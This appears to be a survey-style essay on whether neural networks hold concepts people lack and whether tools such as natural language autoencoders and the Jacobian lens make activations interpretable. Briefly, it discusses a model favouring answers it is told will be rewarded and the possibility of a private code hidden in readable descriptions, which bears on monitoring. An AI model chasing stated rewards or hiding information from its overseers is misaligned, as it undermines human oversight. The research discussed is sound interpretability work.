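The study is therefore modest evidence that a network can have concepts that even experts lack but can learn. It provides little evidence about alien concepts, because the teachability filter was designed to remove whatever another network could not learn. It is more informative about linear decodability, because it shows that a direction can be easy to decode but difficult for even a world champion to understand. A linear readout could measure the direction for each concept, yet Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly, and they admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

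### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose that researchers coin new words for machine concepts. Calling a neuron that roughly tracks sentiment a "sentiment neuron" encourages researchers to assume that the network sorts texts as people do. A new label such as "sentiment_M" would remind them that the network's concept may differ from the human one in ways they have not yet discovered.

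A good word also has to be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to be informative. "Thing" is too general to tell anyone much, while a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful. Finally, people could combine a new word with words they already know to ask questions and give instructions, much as they combine "house" with other words in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

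Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words, using examples of preferred and rejected responses. Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model, one for the length of a response and one for variety among responses. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and its effect on the model's answers gave researchers some indication of what that concept was.

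A critic might say that people can always describe a concept by combining existing words. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible for any concept, but they think the descriptions would often be too cumbersome to use. If so, new words would make machine concepts easier to discuss, but people could understand those concepts without them, and the paper's title is too strong.

Hewitt and colleagues recognise that a word can also refer to something nobody understands. For example, astronomers named dark matter without knowing what it is made of. Someone has learned a machine concept only when they can apply the word for it correctly to new cases, which is roughly what the final puzzles in the chess study tested.

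### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may have alien concepts, which they call *xeno-representations*. In the mathematical part of their argument, they count every set of a network's possible internal states as a property that the states in the set share. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more properties than finite descriptions.

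The proof starts by numbering all the descriptions in some language, which is possible because each is a finite string of symbols. It then assigns a different state to each number and defines a new property. The first state has this property exactly when the first description does not apply to it, the second state has it exactly when the second description does not apply to it, and so on. The new property differs from each described property in at least one state, so no description in the language picks it out.

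The theorem does not show that a network uses any of these indescribable properties. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most properties are arbitrary sets of states with no role in the network's computation. They count a property as a representation only if it tracks some regularity and takes part in the computation.

Another reason the theorem cannot reveal alien concepts is that a real network is a finite program with a finite list of weights. Anyone who has the program and the weights can describe any distinction the network computes, for example as "the inputs for which this neuron's output is above 3". The network therefore computes none of the indescribable properties whose existence Cantor's theorem proves.

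Real networks also have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision, and every property of a finite set has a finite description. Pierucci and colleagues accept this but argue that a gap remains in the length of descriptions. A layer of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2^65,536 states. Describing an arbitrary property could take one bit for each state, far more than any computer could store. But the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at the same precision, which limits the length needed to describe any distinction the model makes.

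Fourteen gigabytes is still far too much for a person to understand, so a network could draw distinctions that have no short description. But the length of a description is a poor guide to whether people have the concept. "This neuron's output is above 3" is short and may mean nothing to anyone. People also recognise faces without being able to state a complete rule for doing so. The mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether networks have concepts that people lack, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open empirical question.

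### Where researchers have looked

Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, that researchers keep finding familiar concepts because of the methods they use. Probes, concept activation vectors and Network Dissection all start from human concepts, and researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by whether people or language models can name the features they find. These methods are good at finding concepts people already have, but that does not show that networks have few other features.

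This is a fair criticism, and the first probes of Othello-GPT show how a familiar set of labels can mislead researchers. It explains why alien concepts could have gone unnoticed, but it is not evidence that they exist. Researchers have found many features they cannot name, and each could be an alien concept, a human concept they have not yet recognised, a mixture of several features, or an artefact of the method that found it.

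Pierucci and colleagues propose three requirements for a candidate feature that people lack a concept for. Researchers must be able to find it repeatedly, show by intervention that it affects the network's behaviour, and show that its structure stays stable while attempts to label it give weak or unstable results. They imagine, for example, a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program. "Violated expectation" would describe it roughly, but the network might be tracking something more precise.

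The third requirement is the weakest because unstable labels can result merely from how a network arranges its activations, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. The case for such a feature therefore depends largely on the interventions, which would have to work much better than interventions on random directions. Even if a candidate passed every test, someone might later find a better explanation for it.

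### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

Donald Davidson raised a more basic objection in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued that we can recognise a creature as having concepts only by interpreting what it says and does, and that to interpret it we have to assume it agrees with us about many things. If we could translate none of its noises, we would have no reason to think they were a language. We could therefore never have grounds to recognise an entirely untranslatable set of concepts.

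Davidson also doubted that partial failures of translation would reveal different concepts. When we cannot make sense of something a speaker says, we can suppose either that they have a different concept or that they have the same concept and a different opinion. He thought no evidence could clearly separate the two.

Schut and colleagues suggest that, in chess, AlphaZero gives less importance to material than people do and more to space and the activity of the pieces. This could mean that it has concepts that people lack, or that it weighs familiar ones differently.

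Pierucci and colleagues offer a reply to the first part of the objection, though they do not direct it at Davidson in particular. They distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. A researcher can specify where a feature is, measure when it is active, and change it to see what happens before knowing what it means. Davidson was thinking of speakers, whom we can usually observe only from the outside. With a network, interventions can provide evidence that a feature is more than noise, and they do not require a translation.

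This reply shows that a feature could be recognisable without being translatable, but it doesn't show that the feature would be a concept. Some quantities affect a network's output without sorting inputs into kinds. For example, the overall length of an activation may make every prediction more or less confident. To show that a feature is a concept, a researcher would also have to find out which inputs it groups together, and ideally when it groups them wrongly. Harding's third condition for representation is that an activation could misrepresent a property. To apply it, the researcher needs some idea of what would count as representing the property correctly, and by forming that idea has begun to translate the feature.

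Davidson's requirement of shared background is also easier to meet because language models have many human concepts. An unfamiliar feature would appear among many familiar ones, and its relations to them would help people interpret it. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a human example. Traditional Polynesian navigators kept track of a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it could not have been, because it was sometimes imaginary. The mistake could be discovered and corrected because the anthropologists and navigators already shared the concepts of islands, stars and voyages.

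Such cases support the view that people can learn an unfamiliar concept if they share enough other concepts with whoever uses it, but they do not prove that people could learn every machine concept. A researcher who has found an unexplained feature and shown that the network uses it can say that nobody understands it yet. Experiments on the network alone cannot show that nobody ever could, because that depends on the limits of human learning.

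## Does a translation into words make an encoding interpretable?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that turn activations into words without anyone first choosing a concept and labelling examples of it. One trains a language model to describe activations in English. The other is a linear readout with a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Either method could reveal a concept that nobody had thought to probe for, but a fluent description may reflect the translator more than the network being described.

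### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced a sparse autoencoder's list of strengths with ordinary text. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description *z* consisting of four or five short passages. The reconstructor sees only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*(*z*). Training minimises

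average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

over activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The team measured success by the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstructions explained. On this measure, always guessing the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

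Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, since they had never received an activation in place of a word. So the team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read text snippets and list the features a language model would need to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the ends of the snippets, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. With this training alone, the two models explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to 0.6–0.8. Training on summaries written without access to the activations therefore accounted for about half of the final score.

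The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the readable descriptions to the summaries and to a penalty for straying too far from them. The method needs no labels, but it starts from another model's predictions of what a language model attends to.

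The two parts could still have used a private code hidden in readable sentences. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added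 the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked roughly half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

The result depended on how the activation was changed. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme.

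Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit mentioned no particular number. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but told it that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led it to give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

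Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this activation affects the model's choice. They point out that it could encode the task's instructions, a belief about the reward or a leaning towards certain answers, and that the same edit could work in all three cases. The experiment tests the vector that the reconstructor builds from the edited text, not each sentence in the original description.

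### False statements that help reconstruction

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which announced the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Yet the explanations often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

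They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim about a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, but both patterns were noisy. A false claim can evidently help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space, as the name of the wrong Korean source would.

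Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction therefore tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If so, someone could replace the rest with a false account of the model's purpose, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. The deletion experiment does not answer this objection, because it covered only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's processing.

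Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, provide the most direct evidence that activations can be reconstructed from false statements. They prepared one autoencoder with deliberately bad guesses instead of sensible summaries. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as the normal ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even in normally prepared autoencoders, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Training two models together can apparently produce false statements that reliably stand for particular activations.

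Descriptions can be useful even when most of their claims are wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in their descriptions. But another language model, given only the descriptions, could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a description is enough to identify the right candidate as long as its true claims distinguish that candidate from the others.

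Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders on three models. A combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so these correlations do not show that better reconstruction requires worse text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found earlier that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, but the writing got worse.

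### True information that earns no reward

The loss can also fail to reward a true description. Lek and colleagues show this for activations and estimates that are both rescaled to length 1, as in the released autoencoders. The squared distance between two such vectors, *h* and *u*, is 2 − 2(*h* · *u*). If a description fits several activations whose average is μ, the best estimate points along μ, and the average error is

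2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is zero, so the error is 2 whatever the reconstructor outputs. A description that correctly rules out the two vertical possibilities leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is also zero, so the error is still 2. The description halves the number of possibilities, but the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

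Lek and colleagues tried a different reconstructor that receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. In the example, the noisy copy might leave it unclear whether the activation is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and knowing that it is horizontal would identify it as (1, 0). This method slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept most of the gains in usefulness. It still rewards predicting the activation, so a false claim that helps with the prediction can earn a reward.

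*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies a stricter standard than reconstruction, judging whether each separate claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. This standard still does not cover how the network later uses the activation.

### Whose knowledge a description expresses

A verbalizer is an extreme case of a powerful readout because it is a complete language model that can draw on facts learned in training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied earlier verbalizers that answer questions about activations, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained for such questions and the text-only model both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer scored 61% and the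 text-only model 68%.

These questions therefore cannot show whether a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also created cases in which the verbalizer had stored facts that the model under study lacked, and its answers often came from those facts. For example, a verbalizer might decode from an activation which person a text is about, and then supply that person's nationality from its own weights.

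Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found some evidence that descriptions of activations can lead to more accurate answers than the text itself. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the document.

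The activations must have carried evidence about these properties, because they were the verbalizer's only input. But Qwen may not have already inferred the properties. For example, an activation might encode old-fashioned phrasing, and the verbalizer might have learned to infer the century from it. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so the text contained evidence that a more capable reader could use.

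Descriptions that explain how a model reached its output should also help people predict what it would do under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 test by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing found that some kinds of usefulness peaked early in training. For example, descriptions became less informative about a book's period with further training, even as reconstruction kept improving.

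### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as what language the input text is in. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025. Developers train oracles on questions whose answers they know from the text, and hope they will also be right on questions whose answers nobody can check. The question selects a concept, much as the labels do for a probe, but a researcher can ask a new question without training a new model.

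Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle can also use the question to guess an answer. In their tests, rewording a question could change scores by about ten points. One oracle's answer to a question about a request to bypass electronic locks was a made-up, unrelated story about memorable brand names. An unprompted description isn't shaped by a question, so an unexpected theme in it is better evidence about the activation than the same theme in an answer to a leading question.

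They also retrained some verbalizers as oracles. These did better than oracles with no earlier training in reading activations, but simpler earlier training, in which a model learned to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked about as well. Much of the skill of reading activations may therefore be the ability to recover the input.

### A direction for every token

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a method with no trained verbalizer. It builds on the logit lens, which applies a model's final step directly to an intermediate activation. The logit lens often gives meaningless words in earlier layers, partly because those layers do not use the same directions as the last one. The *Jacobian lens* first converts the activation with a matrix that approximates the effect of all the layers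 in between:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the activation at layer ℓ for token *t*, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the final activation for the same token or a later one. The derivative is a Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the final activation would change per small change in each entry of the earlier one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. The function "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and *W* is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each token.

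Each row of *WJ*_ℓ is a direction for one token. If an activation has a large product with the direction for "spider", then on average across contexts it would make the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. The Jacobian lens is therefore a linear readout that uses tokens from the model's vocabulary to label directions derived from the model's own computation. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used such slopes for one relation at a time, like the one between musicians and instruments, while the Jacobian lens uses them for everything the model might write.

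The researchers still choose which texts to average over, but the choice seems to matter little. The lens found known intermediate concepts more reliably than the logit lens did, even when the researchers averaged over only ten texts.

Averaging is meant to remove effects that are specific to one context, but it can also hide important effects. Suppose that increasing one entry of an activation raises the score for "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and does nothing in the rest. Its average slope is 1, so the lens detects it. If increasing another entry raises the score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, its average slope is 0, so the lens misses it even though its effect is larger in every context.

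### Swapping a spider for an ant

Interventions can test whether a direction named "spider" works like the concept of a spider. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's readings for "spider" and "ant" and left everything outside the plane of those two directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

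In a rhyming couplet, swapping the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. In a prompt that asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the directions for English words meaning "big" and "long" changed the answer from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". These directions evidently do more than make the model more likely to output one particular token.

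On 50 questions that required an unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, even if the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8".

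A harder test is whether one swap works for many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The word attached to a direction is therefore a good first guess about its role in the model, and interventions can test how accurate that guess is.

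These experiments test the lens more directly than reconstruction tests a description. If the direction had nothing to do with spiders, we would have no reason to expect that replacing it with the direction for "ant" would make the model answer 6. Reconstruction doesn't test a comparable prediction about what the model will do.

### What the words leave out

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a large enough combination of the lens's directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how much of an activation a small number of directions could explain. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were usually active beyond chance. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

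*J-Space* (2026), an article about the method with a small reproduction on an open model, cautions that this figure does not mean 10% of the model's dimensions or of its information. As with reverse *R*², rescaling can change the figure without changing the network's behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how much these directions matter.

To measure the importance of the lens's directions, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for concepts without using the lens. They recorded activations for prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts. The lens's directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of these vectors. The team then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the small part of the item's vector that the lens could read with the same part of another item's vector, the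 new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest of the vector, rescaled to the same size, had this effect 5% of the time.

This comparison favours the lens because the lens is defined by its effect on the words a model produces. Questions with an unspoken step are a fairer test. On these, the part that the lens could read changed the answer 61% of the time, and the rest changed it 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens's readings for the relevant concept fixed, so most of the remaining effect passed through those readings in later layers.

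Other tasks did not depend on the directions named by words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Line breaks gave a similar result. While the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping character counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the next break. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line had, the lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

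The model evidently tracked the line's length in a form the lens did not read, and put it into words only when the task required it. A count of characters is an ordinary human concept, so an encoding outside the verbalizable part can still represent something familiar. Most sparse autoencoder features outside that part seem to concern grammar and similar bookkeeping. But someone who read only the words could miss much of what the model was doing, including things people could easily understand.

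### Concepts longer than one token

The basic Jacobian lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token. On a question that required the concept of photosynthesis, the lens showed only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore added a *template lens*. They asked Claude to write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, averaged the model's activations at the ends of the passages, and used these averages to find a direction for each word. This lens recovered "photosynthesis". Swapping its Tchaikovsky direction with its Beethoven direction also changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German.

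However, someone has to choose the template lens's words in advance, and the lens sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate steps. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a related method that uses the source text and a first token to propose longer candidates, then scores each candidate's direction against the activation.

Longer names would not show how the concepts are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is computing how many legs a spider has or from one that is representing eight spiders. A natural language autoencoder can describe such relations in a sentence, but its description can also include relations that are not in the encoding.

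At some positions, the lens's highest-scoring words made no sense to Gurnee and colleagues. They could not tell whether these readouts were noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they had failed to recognise.
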